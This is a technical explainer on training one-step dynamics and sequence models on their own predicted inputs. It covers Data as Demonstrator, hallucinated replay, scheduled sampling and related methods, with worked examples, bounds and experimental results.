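The user needs recorded trajectories and a method for fitting one-step predictions. For a system without actions, the procedure is:

1. Put every pair of consecutive real states $(s_t,s_{t+1})$ into a data set $D$ and fit a first model to it.
2. Start the current model at the first real state of each trajectory and roll it out for the trajectory's full length, which gives predicted states $\hat s_1,\hat s_2,\hat s_3,\dots$
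3. Pair each predicted state with its time-aligned target, the real state one step later: $(\hat s_1,s_2),\ (\hat s_2,s_3),\dots$
4. Add these pairs to $D$, keep everything already in it, and fit a new model to the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a chosen number of times, then return the model with the lowest error on a separate set of validation trajectories.

The regression treats a predicted state in $D$ like any other input. The fit needs no gradient through the rollout, so the learner can be a random forest, which averages many decision trees and isn't differentiable. Minimising the error of the whole rollout directly is hard even for a linear model $s_{t+1}=As_t$, because the prediction for step $t$ contains the matrix power $A^t$, which makes the loss non-convex in $A$. Each round of Data as Demonstrator only has to solve a one-step regression, which has a closed-form solution for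 a linear model with squared loss.

Each round adds about as many pairs as the recordings supplied at the start. After 50 rounds, real pairs make up about 2% of $D$, which still contains pairs from the earliest models' rollouts. *Training Strategies for Time Series* (Venkatraman, 2017) suggests starting some rollouts from later points in the recordings and ignoring predicted states that are far from the recorded ones. Otherwise, the large corrections late in a rollout count as much as the small ones near its start, and a weak learner may fail to improve.

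### What the added pairs teach

For example, if the real system is $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t$ and the model's current slope is 0.95, a start of 1 gives recorded states of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 but predicted states of 0.95, 0.9025 and 0.857. The algorithm pairs the predicted 0.95 with the recorded 0.81 as the training target. The real system would take 0.95 to 0.855, so the pair misrepresents the dynamics and instead teaches the model to return to the recorded path.

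The next pair, 0.9025 to 0.729, is further off, since the true dynamics would take 0.9025 to 0.812. Each target removes all the accumulated error in one step, so the corrections become less like the real dynamics as the rollout drifts.

A flexible model can learn the false pair as an exception. It then maps 1 to 0.9, 0.9 to 0.81, and 0.95 also to 0.81, so a rollout that has drifted up to 0.95 rejoins the recording at the next step. But when the real system is at 0.95, the model still predicts 0.81, which is off by 0.045.

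A straight line through the origin can't fit such an exception. Suppose the recording holds only the three states 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Least squares on its two real pairs gives a slope of exactly 0.9, but adding the false pair lowers the slope to 0.884. The new model's predictions shrink too fast, so the next round adds a pair that raises the slope again. Over the following rounds it climbs through 0.891 and 0.895 back towards the 0.9 that least squares found without the false pairs.

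The trade can be worthwhile when ordinary regression is biased. Suppose a noisy sensor records the same system. Noise in the inputs flattens a fitted line, so the one-step slope may come out at 0.8 however much data the modeller collects. The rollout then gives 0.8, 0.64 and so on, while the recordings average about 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The added pairs, 0.8 to 0.81 and 0.64 to 0.729, are also false, since the real system would take 0.8 to 0.72. But they raise the slope, which counteracts the bias and improves the rollouts.

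Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, prove a result for linear systems that supports this. If the model class contains the true dynamics and the data include the full state, a one-step model fitted in the ordinary way has the lowest prediction error of the three approaches they compare, given enough data. Under partial observation or sensor noise, this advantage can disappear. They cite Data as Demonstrator as a remedy for such misspecified cases but don't include it in their comparison.

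The trade also does little harm when the predicted state can't occur. A pendulum on a string of length 1 always lies on a circle, but a model that predicts its horizontal and vertical position can put it slightly outside. The real system has no next state from there, so a training pair that leads back to the circle doesn't contradict the true dynamics.

Returning to the recorded path is often good enough for forecasts that start from states like the recorded ones and follow similar actions. Planning is harder because it also requires accurate predictions away from that path. For example, comparing pushes for a pole that leans three degrees requires predicting how the pole would fall from three degrees. A model that has learned to move the pole back to the recorded two degrees will make the situation look safer than it is.

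### The no-regret guarantee

Because of the parallel with imitation learning described earlier, Venkatraman and colleagues can apply DAgger's guarantee to Data as Demonstrator. The recording serves as the expert, and the environment only passes each prediction back as the next input.

Data as Demonstrator can correct the drift because its targets are time-aligned. Since $f(\hat s_t)=\hat s_{t+1}$, a model's loss on a pair $(\hat s_t,s_{t+1})$ from its own rollout is the distance between the predicted and recorded states at step $t+1$. A model with low loss on its own pairs therefore has accurate rollouts, even if the true dynamics would not take $\hat s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. But the algorithm fits each new model to pairs from earlier models' rollouts, and the new model's rollouts will produce different pairs.

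Let $\ell_n(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ on the pairs that the rollouts of model $f_n$ produce. A learning procedure has no regret if, as the number of rounds $N$ grows,

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(f_n)\;-\;\min_f\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(f)\;\longrightarrow\;0.$$

The first term is the average rollout error of the successive models. The second, $\beta_N$, is the loss of the best single model one could choose after seeing all the pairs. At least one model in the sequence is no worse than the average, so its rollout error is at most $\beta_N$ plus a term that vanishes.

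Refitting to all the data so far is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Squared loss with a penalty on large weights is strongly convex for linear models and kernel regression. For these models, Venkatraman also shows that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the rollout length $T$, one of the models fitted in those rounds has a total error of at most order $T\beta_N$. By contrast, the general Lipschitz bound for an expanding model grows exponentially in $T$.

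The guarantee is only as good as $\beta_N$, which depends on pairs that the algorithm itself creates. Suppose another recording of the shrinking system starts at 0.95. The data then contain the real pair 0.95 to 0.855 and the added pair 0.95 to 0.81, and no function can fit both. If the pairs are equally common, minimizing squared loss gives a prediction of 0.8325, which is wrong for both. Further rounds don't remove such conflicts, so the theorem still holds but guarantees little. Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge that either conflicting inputs prevent the learner from finding a good model or performance is good after enough rounds.

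The theorem also doesn't identify which model is the good one, and it may not be the last, so the algorithm needs its validation step. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of fresh trajectories in every round, but in practice all rounds reuse one batch. The argument from strong convexity doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex in the weights.

### Pendulums, helicopters and video textures

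The 2015 experiments covered three simulated physical systems and five video textures, which are short clips of repetitive motion such as a waving flag. Two of the simulated systems, a pendulum and a cart-pole, moved without control, and each had 1,000 trajectories of 30 steps. The third was a helicopter with 21 state variables and a controller meant to keep it hovering. For the videos, Venkatraman and colleagues took every fifth frame of online footage, compressed the frames with principal component analysis, and split them into trajectories of 16 to 26 steps.

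The experiments used two learners, random Fourier features and a random forest. Random Fourier features approximate kernel regression by passing the state through sines and cosines of 500 random frequencies and fitting a linear model to the results. The table gives the average rollout error on the held-out tenth of the trajectories, relative to the size of the signal and apparently in percent. In each cell, the first number comes from one-step training and the second from Data as Demonstrator.

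| Benchmark | Random Fourier features | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 6.0 → 3.3 | – |
| Cart and pole | 19.7 → 8.5 | 18.2 → 11.9 |
| Helicopter | 44.2 → 25.3 | 33.9 → 33.8 |
| Flag | 80.7 → 67.2 | 86.3 → 29.4 |
| Fireplace | 92.8 → 81.4 | 97.3 → 91.2 |
| Beach | 48.0 → 38.4 | 88.8 → 21.5 |
| Pump jack | 18.6 → 15.4 | – |
| Wind farm | 39.8 → 38.8 | – |

The method lowered the error in every case, but by very different amounts. With random Fourier features, it cut the error on the physical systems by 43% to 57%. With the random forest, the error barely fell on the helicopter but fell a great deal on two of the videos. On the flag and the beach, the forest did worse than random Fourier features after one-step training but much better after Data as Demonstrator. Perhaps a forest can treat distorted images separately from real ones, as in the exception at 0.95, while a smoother regression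 has to compromise between them. Part of the gain may also come from coarser trees, which Venkatraman used as the data set grew to prevent overfitting.

In the fireplace video, the one-step model's rollout faded to the average image about halfway through. Data as Demonstrator produced crisper flames, but its error of 81 means they mostly didn't match the recording. The pump jack and the wind farm repeat the same motion, so the one-step model had already captured most of what it could.

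The rollout error didn't fall in every round. The one-step loss on the growing data set rose at first because the added pairs made the regression harder, then levelled off once new rollouts resembled earlier ones.

### Slot cars

In the unstable slot-car model described earlier, the pull towards the recording agrees with the physics. When Venkatraman and colleagues applied Data as Demonstrator to the matrix that carries the state forward, its largest eigenvalue fell from 1.0122 to 0.9986, so an error shrinks to about two thirds of its size over 300 steps instead of growing. The root mean squared error at 300 steps fell from 0.541 to 0.029.

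At 50 steps, the method reduced the error slightly, from 0.0125 to 0.0120. At 150 steps, the paper's table gives 0.0208 with the method and 0.000435 without it. The baseline figure looks like a misprint for 0.0435, because it would make the unstable model far more accurate at 150 steps than at 50, and the paper reports that the method helped at every horizon in the table.

The gains on the other data sets were smaller. On a second slot-car recording, the error at 300 steps fell from 0.0087 to 0.0079, and the original model was better at some horizons. On a simulated cart and pole, it fell by about a quarter, from 222.9 to 165.4.

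A pull towards stability would be less useful for an unstable system. If the true slope in the earlier example were 1.1 and the model's slope were 1.15, adding one pair would lower the fitted slope to 1.08, and the model would then underestimate how fast the state grows.

### Controlled systems and real robots

*Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to systems with actions. The added pairs have the form $(\hat s_t,a_t)\to s_{t+1}$, where $a_t$ is the recorded action. The controller doesn't choose a new action for the predicted state, because it will run on the real system and never encounter that state.

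Data as Demonstrator was placed inside the data-collection loop of Ross and Bagnell. The outer loop runs each new controller on the real system to address planner-induced shift, while Data as Demonstrator refits the model within that loop to address model-induced shift. The rollouts were shorter than the control task, partly because improving long forecasts can make predictions of the next few steps worse, and one bad early action can be disastrous on an unstable machine such as a helicopter.

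The baseline in all the tests was the outer loop with ordinary one-step fitting. In a task where a simulated helicopter had to reach a hover from up to 10 metres away, Venkatraman reports that adding Data as Demonstrator dramatically lowered the control cost. With random exploration flights, the baseline often failed to produce a stable controller, while the combined method succeeded with either random or expert flights. Data as Demonstrator made no significant difference when the team left out the exploration data, however, so corrected rollouts evidently couldn't replace real data from a wider range of flight.

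Data as Demonstrator produced a significant gain on a real wheeled robot, the Videre Erratic. The robot drove to a target by executing a planned sequence of velocities without feedback, so reaching the target depended entirely on the accuracy of the rollout. The evidence is weak because there were only three trials and the costs are in arbitrary units. The improvement was small on a Baxter, a robot arm with seven joints. Venkatraman attributes this to noise in the chain of motors and to the simplicity of the task, in which every joint has its own motor.

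On a simulated cart and pole, the method helped less when random disturbances affected the motor, which supports the explanation from noise. These disturbances make the same commands produce a slightly different trajectory each time, so the time-aligned target includes chance events that the rollout didn't share.

### Use since 2025

Models are still trained on predicted inputs paired with recorded targets, often under the name scheduled sampling. Bengio and colleagues published that method for recurrent networks later in 2015. It replaces some real inputs with predictions during a single training run, so it needs no separate rounds of rollout and refitting.

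*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) applies it to a fast substitute for an accident simulator. The model takes a short history as input, typically ten time points 15 minutes apart. During training, it first predicts the continuous measurements at the last of these points. This prediction then replaces the real values with a probability that rises from 0 to 0.5 over the first eight passes through the data. The loss still compares the output with the true next state, but the model trains only on one-step errors, not on those that build up over a long rollout. The paper also selects the final version by its error on real histories, whereas Data as Demonstrator evaluates rollouts.

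*Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025) describes a model that forecasts how power grids respond to disturbances. After ordinary training, a fine-tuning phase gradually raises the share of inputs that come from the model's own predictions, until it runs entirely on its own output.

In *BAgger*, Po, Chan and colleagues (2025) keep the rounds and the growing data set but take their corrections from reversed video. Their video model generates a continuation from real frames, and the continuation tends to deteriorate. Played backwards, the clip begins with damaged frames and ends with real ones, so it gives the model an example of smooth recovery instead of a jump to the recorded path. Reversal also creates unrealistic motion, such as smoke sinking into a fire. The team therefore labels each clip as a reversed video in the text prompt, which should help the model keep backward motion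 separate from forward motion.

They measured drift in 50-second videos by how far average image quality fell below that of the first fifth. The drop was 7.3 points for a model trained only on real videos. It rose to 11.8 after one round of corrections, because the model had swung from oversaturated colours to washed-out ones, then fell to 5.9 after two rounds and 3.6 after three. The slope in the shrinking system also overshot, going from 0.95 to 0.884 before moving back towards 0.9.

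## When does hallucinated replay work, and when does it fail?

Venkatraman and colleagues developed Data as Demonstrator for forecasting. A year earlier, in *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (2014), Talvitie had proposed nearly the same training pairs for planning, under the name hallucinated replay. In later papers, Talvitie worked out when such training helps a planner and when it damages a good model, which depends largely on whether the environment is random.

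### Training on sampled inputs

Hallucinated replay runs the model alongside the real environment and gives both the same actions. Suppose the environment passes through the states $s_1,s_2,s_3,s_4$ while the model, starting from $s_1$, samples $z_2$ and then $z_3$. Ordinary training uses the pair $s_3\to s_4$. Hallucinated replay adds the pair $z_3\to s_4$, which trains the model to predict the real state $s_4$ from its own flawed sample $z_3$. Hallucinated replay (2014) updates the model continually while the agent acts, whereas Data as Demonstrator refits a model in rounds to a fixed batch of recordings.

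Talvitie tested hallucinated replay on Mini-Golf, a game played on a black-and-white image of 20 by 3 pixels. The agent chooses when to hit a ball. The ball knocks down a wall, bounces back to the left edge, returns, and then falls into a pit unless a sliding cover is over the pit. The model predicts each pixel from the pixels around it in the last two images. A neighbourhood nine pixels wide is enough for perfect predictions, but Talvitie allowed only seven. That leaves the model without enough information to predict whether the ball is about to bounce off a wall, so it sometimes turns a pixel beside the ball black by mistake. No real image contains this stray pixel, and further errors spread from it until the rollout is unreadable.

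Agents that planned with a model trained only on real images did no better than agents that acted at random. Agents that planned with a model trained with hallucinated replay played almost perfectly, although the models' one-step predictions had not improved and in one variant were much worse. The retrained model still produced a stray black pixel, but it had learned that such a pixel turns white in the next image.

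The variant with poor one-step predictions replaced both input images with samples from rollouts of varying length. It also led to worse planning than a simpler variant that replaced only one. Talvitie suspected that noisy images from long rollouts had impaired the model's early training, a problem that returned and was worse in the later experiments.

Two additions to the game show that a small flaw can ruin ordinary training. In one, a digit at the bottom of the screen displayed the reward when the episode ended. The model's pixel neighbourhood was too small to predict the digit, but its reward predictor had learned to rely on it, because the digit was always right on real screens. In rollouts the digit was unreliable, so planning failed. Hallucinated replay didn't make the predicted digit more accurate, but it made the reward prediction depend on the ball's position instead. In the other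 addition, a column of blinking lights had no effect on the game, but the model's errors about the lights spread to pixels that did affect it.

The benefit of hallucinated replay depended on how limited the model was. Talvitie varied the number of hidden units in a neural network that took the full nine-pixel neighbourhood as input. The smallest networks couldn't make sensible predictions under any training, and the largest didn't need hallucinated replay. It helped the networks in between, which could capture some of the dynamics but not all of them.

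### Two models with the same one-step error

In Shooter with moving bullseyes, two models can have the same one-step error, yet the targets disappear from one model's rollouts and remain in the other's, which makes the second model useful for planning. The models differ only in what they predict from distorted images. Hallucinated replay trains a model on such images by pairing an input that contains a damaged target with an output in which the target is intact.

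Talvitie turned this observation into a theorem in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For the simple planner described earlier, which averages the rewards over many rollouts, here of $T$ steps, it bounds how far the model's errors can push this average from the true value.

Suppose that the environment is deterministic, and let $\sigma(s,a)$ be the state that really follows $s$ and $a$. The model may be stochastic, and $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability it gives to $s'$. Draw one sequence of actions and play it in both the environment and the model. At step $t$ the environment is in $s_t$, the model is in $z_t$, and both receive the action $a_t$. Two errors can then be defined, with $\mathbf E$ standing for the average over starting points, action sequences and the model's samples:

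$$e_t=\mathbf E\big[1-\hat P(\sigma(s_t,a_t)\mid s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad h_t=\mathbf E\big[1-\hat P(\sigma(s_t,a_t)\mid z_t,a_t)\big].$$

The first is the ordinary one-step error, for a prediction from the real state. The second is the hallucinated one-step error, for a prediction of the same real state from the model's sample. Let $d_t$ be the multi-step error, found by adding up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every state-action pair at step $t$, averaged over starting points. If each reward lies between 0 and $M$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$, Theorem 8 reads

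$$\text{value error}\;\le\; M\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}d_t\;\le\;2M\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}h_t\;\le\;\frac{2M}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(\gamma^t-\gamma^T)\,e_t .$$

The multi-step error gives the tightest bound on the value error, followed by the hallucinated one-step error and then the ordinary one-step error.

The multi-step error directly affects the error in value, because a value is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, and each unit of misplaced probability changes that sum by at most $M$.

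The hallucinated error $h_t$ is the chance that the model's next sample differs from the real next state. For any one action sequence, the real system is in only one state, so the multi-step error at step $t+1$ is exactly $2h_t$. Averaging over many sequences can only let errors cancel.

The link to the one-step error uses the counting argument from the discussion of error growth. If a rollout is in the wrong state at step $t+1$, it must have left the real path at some earlier step, from a real state, so $h_t\le e_1+\dots+e_t$. Adding up these sums with their discounts gives the last expression, which counts a rollout as wrong at every step after it leaves the real path.

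The difference can be large. For example, with $M=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $T=15$, suppose two models are both wrong 10% of the time from real states, but one returns to the real path with probability 0.9 from any wrong state and the other never returns. The bound from the one-step error is 8.1 for both, which is useless because the total discounted reward over 15 steps can't exceed 7.9. The bound from the hallucinated error is 1.4 for the model that recovers and 5.8 for the one that doesn't.

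The multi-step error would be an even better training target than the hallucinated error, but it is hard to minimise directly. Minimising the hallucinated error requires only one-step fitting, with the model's own predicted states as inputs.

The theorem is better suited to images made of a few discrete colours than to the continuous measurements of a cart and pole. It counts a sample as correct only if it matches the real next state exactly. Samples of continuous measurements almost never match exactly, so $h_t$ is close to 1 however good the model is.

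### When the model and the world toss different coins

Hallucinated replay requires determinism. Talvitie shows this with the fair coin mentioned earlier, which is tossed once and then stays as it landed. A perfect model samples its own toss independently, so its result differs from the real one half the time. When the two differ, the hallucinated error counts the model's correct prediction as completely wrong, even though the model's one-step and multi-step errors are both zero.

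Training on such pairs makes a perfect model worse. When the input is tails, the target is heads half the time, because the real coin is independent of the simulated one. The best fit is therefore a model that flips the coin afresh at every step. Even if half the training pairs with tails as input come from real recordings, the best fit still changes tails to heads a quarter of the time.

A random policy can cause the same fault in a deterministic world. Suppose the agent sets the coin to heads or tails at random and then leaves it alone. If the policy chooses separately in the model and in the world, the two will again disagree half the time. Drawing the actions once and using them in both places fixes this for a blind policy, which chooses actions without looking at the state. For a policy that depends on the state, the modeller has two poor options. If the policy acts on the model's state,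 its actions may differ from the real ones. If the modeller instead copies the real actions, as Oh and colleagues did for Atari games in 2015, the model may never train on the combinations of state and action that arise when it is used.

The blindness assumption still allows some common kinds of rollout. Choosing actions uniformly at random is blind, and Talvitie calls it by far the most common way to run such rollouts. Random shooting and the cross-entropy method score fixed sequences of actions, which are also blind. A policy trained inside a world model, as in Dreamer, chooses actions based on the current state, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

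Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for calling the coin correctly a moment after seeing it. In the real world, an agent that looks first always wins. In a model that re-tosses the coin at every step, looking doesn't help, and the agent wins half the time. An agent that commits to "heads" in advance has an expected reward of one half in both. The model still gives the right odds at each separate step, which is enough for evaluating a fixed sequence of actions, but it loses the connection between steps that a reactive policy depends on.

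Talvitie argues that many real problems are deterministic, because experimenters often add randomness to a simulator only to stand in for complicated physics, such as a robot's wheels slipping on debris. I would not rely too heavily on this argument.

The theorem requires a deterministic environment, but a model's input usually covers only part of the environment. If something outside the camera's view determines how the coin falls, the toss is effectively random given that input, and the model again learns from the mismatched pairs to re-toss the coin.

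Sensor noise is harmless to hallucinated replay if it is fresh in every measurement and has no effect on what happens next. Talvitie notes that a sampled input then differs from the recorded one only in its noise.

### Hallucinated DAgger-MC

The theorem leads to an algorithm, which builds on Ross and Bagnell's loop of collecting data with the current policy and refitting the model. Their guarantee assumes a nearly optimal planner. Talvitie (2015), in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning*, found that the loop can perform poorly with a weaker one, and derived a version called DAgger-MC for planners that average random rollouts. Hallucinated DAgger-MC changes the training pairs. It keeps a separate model for each step of the rollout, so that the model for step 3 always receives samples from the model for step 2. Talvitie lists the procedure as follows:

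1. Collect some initial data, fit the models and compute a first policy.
2. Choose a real starting state and action. Half of the starts come from running the current policy. A quarter come from an exploration distribution, a set of states that a good policy would be likely to visit. The rest combine initial states, or states one step after an exploration state, with the current policy's action.
3. From there, run the environment and the models side by side with the same blindly chosen actions. At each step $t$, store the model's state, the action and the next real state in the data set for step $t$.
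4. After a set number of such rollouts, update each model on its own data set and compute a new policy.
5. Repeat from step 2.

DAgger-MC differs only in step 3, where it stores the real state as the input. Both algorithms must be able to set the environment to chosen states, which is easy in a video game but often impossible with a robot.

The guarantee compares the average of all the policies produced with any other policy. The shortfall in value is at most

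$$\frac{8M}{1-\gamma}\,c\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(\text{best error}_t+\text{regret}_t\big)+\text{planner error}.$$

Here $c$ is the largest ratio between how often the other policy reaches a state-action pair and how often the exploration distribution supplies it. The best error is the hallucinated error of the best available model for step $t$, judged in hindsight, and the regret shrinks to zero over time if the learning method is no-regret. The result doesn't guarantee the best combination of models, because the algorithm never accepts a slightly worse model at step 2 that might give the model at step 3 easier inputs.

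Talvitie tested the algorithm on Shooter. The planner ran 50 random rollouts of 15 steps at every decision. Each iteration added 500 training rollouts, and the policy then played an episode of 30 steps. The training rollouts started short and grew one step longer every ten iterations, because early rollouts are mostly nonsense. The results are averages over 50 trials.

When the bullseyes moved, no model in the class was perfect. DAgger-MC failed, whether it used one model or a separate model per step, while Hallucinated DAgger-MC found a good policy. When the bullseyes were fixed, the class did contain a perfect model, and DAgger-MC did well while Hallucinated DAgger-MC did worse. In theory, the hallucinated version should catch up. The model for the first step trains only on real states, so it can become perfect. Its samples are then real states, so the next model can become perfect too,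 and so on through the rollout. But until the earlier models are perfect, the later ones train on noisy inputs.

The comparison with moving bullseyes fairly tests the training pairs, since the two algorithms otherwise work alike. It's less informative about learning from scratch, because the exploration states came from the optimal policy.

### How training can feed on its own errors

Keeping 14 models for a 15-step rollout is resource-intensive, and each model gets only one training pair per rollout, whereas a single shared model would get all of them. When Talvitie tried a shared model in the version with fixed bullseyes, it did well with short training rollouts, but performance collapsed as they lengthened, even though a perfect model was available.

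The shared model's parameters determine both its predictions and its future training inputs. Suppose a deep rollout has erased a target that still exists in the real game. The training pair then has an empty space as input and a target as the correct output, so the model learns that targets can appear in empty space. In the next iteration, it puts targets where none belong, which produces stranger inputs and larger corrections.

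Separate models break this loop because no model can influence its own inputs. Keeping training rollouts short is a less resource-intensive remedy. In Talvitie's experiment, the shorter the rollouts were, the better the shared model performed. A later version of the algorithm, in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, used only the first step of each rollout for the first ten iterations and the first two steps after that. No theory establishes how short the rollouts must be, and the guarantee no longer applies.

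Data as Demonstrator also uses one model for all steps, so the same loop can arise despite its no-regret guarantee, which depends on the quality of the accumulated pairs.

### When the true reward function fails

Hallucinated training of the dynamics isn't always enough. In another version of Shooter, Talvitie kept the bullseyes still but gave the model too small a neighbourhood to correctly draw the explosion that follows a hit. The true reward function depends on that explosion. Rollouts never contained a proper one, so shooting earned no reward during planning, and Hallucinated DAgger-MC failed even though the reward function was correct on every real screen.

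The remedy applies the same idea to rewards. The reward function trains on the model's images, with the real reward at the same step as the target. A corresponding bound holds, again for deterministic environments and blind policies:

$$\text{value error}\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf E\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|,$$

where $R$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one. The bound has no term for errors in the state. A rollout can look nothing like the game and still support good decisions, provided its rewards arrive on time. With this change, the agent did about as well as one that planned with a perfect model. In the version where the dynamics model could be perfect, the change also brought Hallucinated DAgger-MC level with DAgger-MC, so part of the cost seen earlier came from a reward function that couldn't read slightly damaged images.

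### Scheduled sampling and Huszár's objection

Language researchers ran into the coin problem at about the same time. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) trained networks that generate a sentence one token (here, a word) at a time. Before each prediction, the network randomly receives either the real previous token or one it has generated itself. The target is always the real next token. The probability $p$ of supplying the real previous token starts near 1 and falls during training. One of their schedules sets $p$ to $k/(k+e^{i/k})$ at the $i$-th batch of training examples. With $k=1000$, $p$ reaches one half after about 6,900 batches.

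On image captions, the method raised BLEU-4, a score for overlap with captions written by people, from 28.8 to 30.6, and it helped Bengio and colleagues win a captioning competition. Replacing tokens with words drawn uniformly at random gave 29.2, so some of the gain had little to do with the network's own mistakes. A network that always trained on its own tokens scored only 11.2. Randomly choosing whether to use the network's own tokens once per sentence, instead of once per token, did about as badly.

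Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, objected that the method aims at the wrong distribution. Take sequences of two tokens, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with $P$ for the true probabilities and $Q$ for the model's. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}[P_{x_1}\|Q_{x_1}]+p\,\mathbf E_{z\sim P_{x_1}}\mathrm{KL}[P_{x_2|z}\|Q_{x_2|z}]+(1-p)\,\mathbf E_{z\sim Q_{x_1}}\mathrm{KL}[P_{x_2}\|Q_{x_2|z}],$$

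where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $z$ is the first token the model receives. In the last term, the real $x_2$ followed a real first token that the model never saw. The term therefore pulls the prediction towards $P_{x_2}$, the overall frequency of the second token, whatever $z$ is. Once the model has the first token right, the best prediction for the second is

$$Q_{x_2|z}=p\,P_{x_2|z}+(1-p)\,P_{x_2}.$$

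For Talvitie's coin with $p=0.5$, this gives a 75% chance that the coin keeps showing the side it landed on, the same damage as before. At $p=0$ the two tokens become independent. For example, if half the captions for a picture read "a dog runs" and half read "two dogs run", a model that sampled each word based only on its position could produce "a dogs run".

Such a method is statistically inconsistent, because it doesn't converge to the truth even with more data and a more flexible model. Huszár suggests that the captioning network succeeded anyway because training stopped before it reached the optimum. This is a guess, but it fits the poor score of the network that always used its own tokens. Bengio and colleagues instead attribute that score to a failure to learn at all from such poor inputs, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

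Their other results suggest that the objection matters less when the output is nearly deterministic. In parsing, where the network writes out the grammatical structure of a sentence, most sentences have only one correct answer. Scheduled sampling raised the accuracy score (F1) from 86.5 to 88.1. If the sentence fixes every token of the answer, then $P_{x_2|z}$ and $P_{x_2}$ are the same for that sentence and the pull does no harm. This condition parallels Talvitie's requirement that the environment be deterministic. The evidence is modest because the training set was small and Bengio and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gain came from less overfitting.

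The method can also slow training. As *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out, each generated token depends on the ones before it, so the training inputs have to be produced in order. Recurrent networks already process sequences in order, and Bengio and colleagues saw no meaningful slowdown. Networks that can process all positions in parallel lose that advantage.

### Later answers to randomness

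In 2014, Talvitie sketched a possible solution, which was to keep only the sampled inputs whose random outcomes match those in the recorded data. If the real coin landed heads, for example, the model would train only on rollouts that also show heads. It is hard to recognise which rollouts match, especially when the state is an image and the random event is only part of it.

A recent video method gets a similar effect without having to recognise anything. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling*, work with diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. During training, they take a real frame $x$ and mix it with noise,

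$$x_{\tau}=(1-\tau)\,x+\tau\cdot\text{noise},$$

and let the model remove the noise again. The result contains the model's typical errors but remains close to the real frame. The model does this for each frame in turn, using the frames it has already altered as history, so errors can pass from one frame to the next. It then learns to predict the real frames from the altered history.

The level $\tau$ controls how much the model may change the history. At $\tau=0$ the history is real, and the method is teacher forcing. At low $\tau$, a noised picture of a coin still shows heads, so the altered frame should also show heads and agree with the target. Near $\tau=1$ the noise hides the coin, the model has to sample the outcome again, and the old mismatch returns. Guo and colleagues describe this as a choice between faithfulness to the history and freedom to correct errors. They draw $\tau$ mostly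 from intermediate values and shift it towards low noise, because better models make smaller errors. They also begin with a period of teacher forcing, since an untrained model's errors don't resemble the ones it will make later. Talvitie started with short rollouts for the same reason.

This is only a partial solution, because every altered frame starts from a noisy copy of the real one, so the history can't stray as far as it would in a free rollout. Guo and colleagues report video quality comparable to that of methods that rely on a teacher model, and better consistency in longer videos. These tests measure how videos look, not whether the model gets the probabilities of random events right.

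BAgger, the reversed-video method described above, avoids the mismatch by taking the damaged frames and the good frames they lead back to from the same clip, rather than pairing a rollout with a separate recording. Both sets of frames therefore share the same chance events. To keep the model from learning to produce damage, Po and colleagues divide each reversed clip into seven chunks, supply the first four as history, and compute the loss only on the last three.

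This relies on the assumption that a video played backwards is still plausible, which is harder to accept for a dynamics model with actions. If a cart rolls to a stop through friction, the reversed recording shows it starting to move without a push. A planner using a model trained on such recordings would plan as if the cart could do that.

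## Does training on several steps at once help?

Data as Demonstrator and hallucinated replay change the training inputs but still train the model to predict one step at a time. A modeller can instead change the loss to measure the error of a whole rollout. A modeller can also train a model to predict a state several steps ahead directly from the present state, which avoids feeding predictions back in as inputs.

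### A loss on the whole rollout

The multi-step loss starts the model at a real state $s_t$, rolls it out for $h$ steps with the recorded actions, and compares each prediction with the state recorded at that time:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{h}\alpha_j\,\|\hat s_{t+j}-s_{t+j}\|^2 .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. With $h=1$, this is the ordinary one-step loss. Training with this loss still produces a one-step model of the same size, which takes its own predictions as input during a rollout.

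Abbeel, Ganapathi and Ng used an early version of multi-step training in 2005 to model helicopters. Their lagged error is the squared error of forecasts one, two and more steps ahead, averaged over the recording.

Data as Demonstrator makes the same comparisons, because it also pairs a rollout with the recording step by step. It differs in how it adjusts the parameters. In a rollout, $\theta$ affects the second prediction twice, once when the model makes that prediction and once through the first prediction, which is its input:

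$$\frac{d\hat s_{t+2}}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}(\hat s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}_{\text{effect on the second step itself}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}(\hat s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,\frac{d\hat s_{t+1}}{d\theta}}_{\text{effect through the first prediction}}$$

Data as Demonstrator leaves out the second term because it stores $\hat s_{t+1}$ in the data set as a fixed value. For this reason, Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) class it as data augmentation in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, together with hallucinated replay and the 2005 helicopter work. Their own method keeps both terms.

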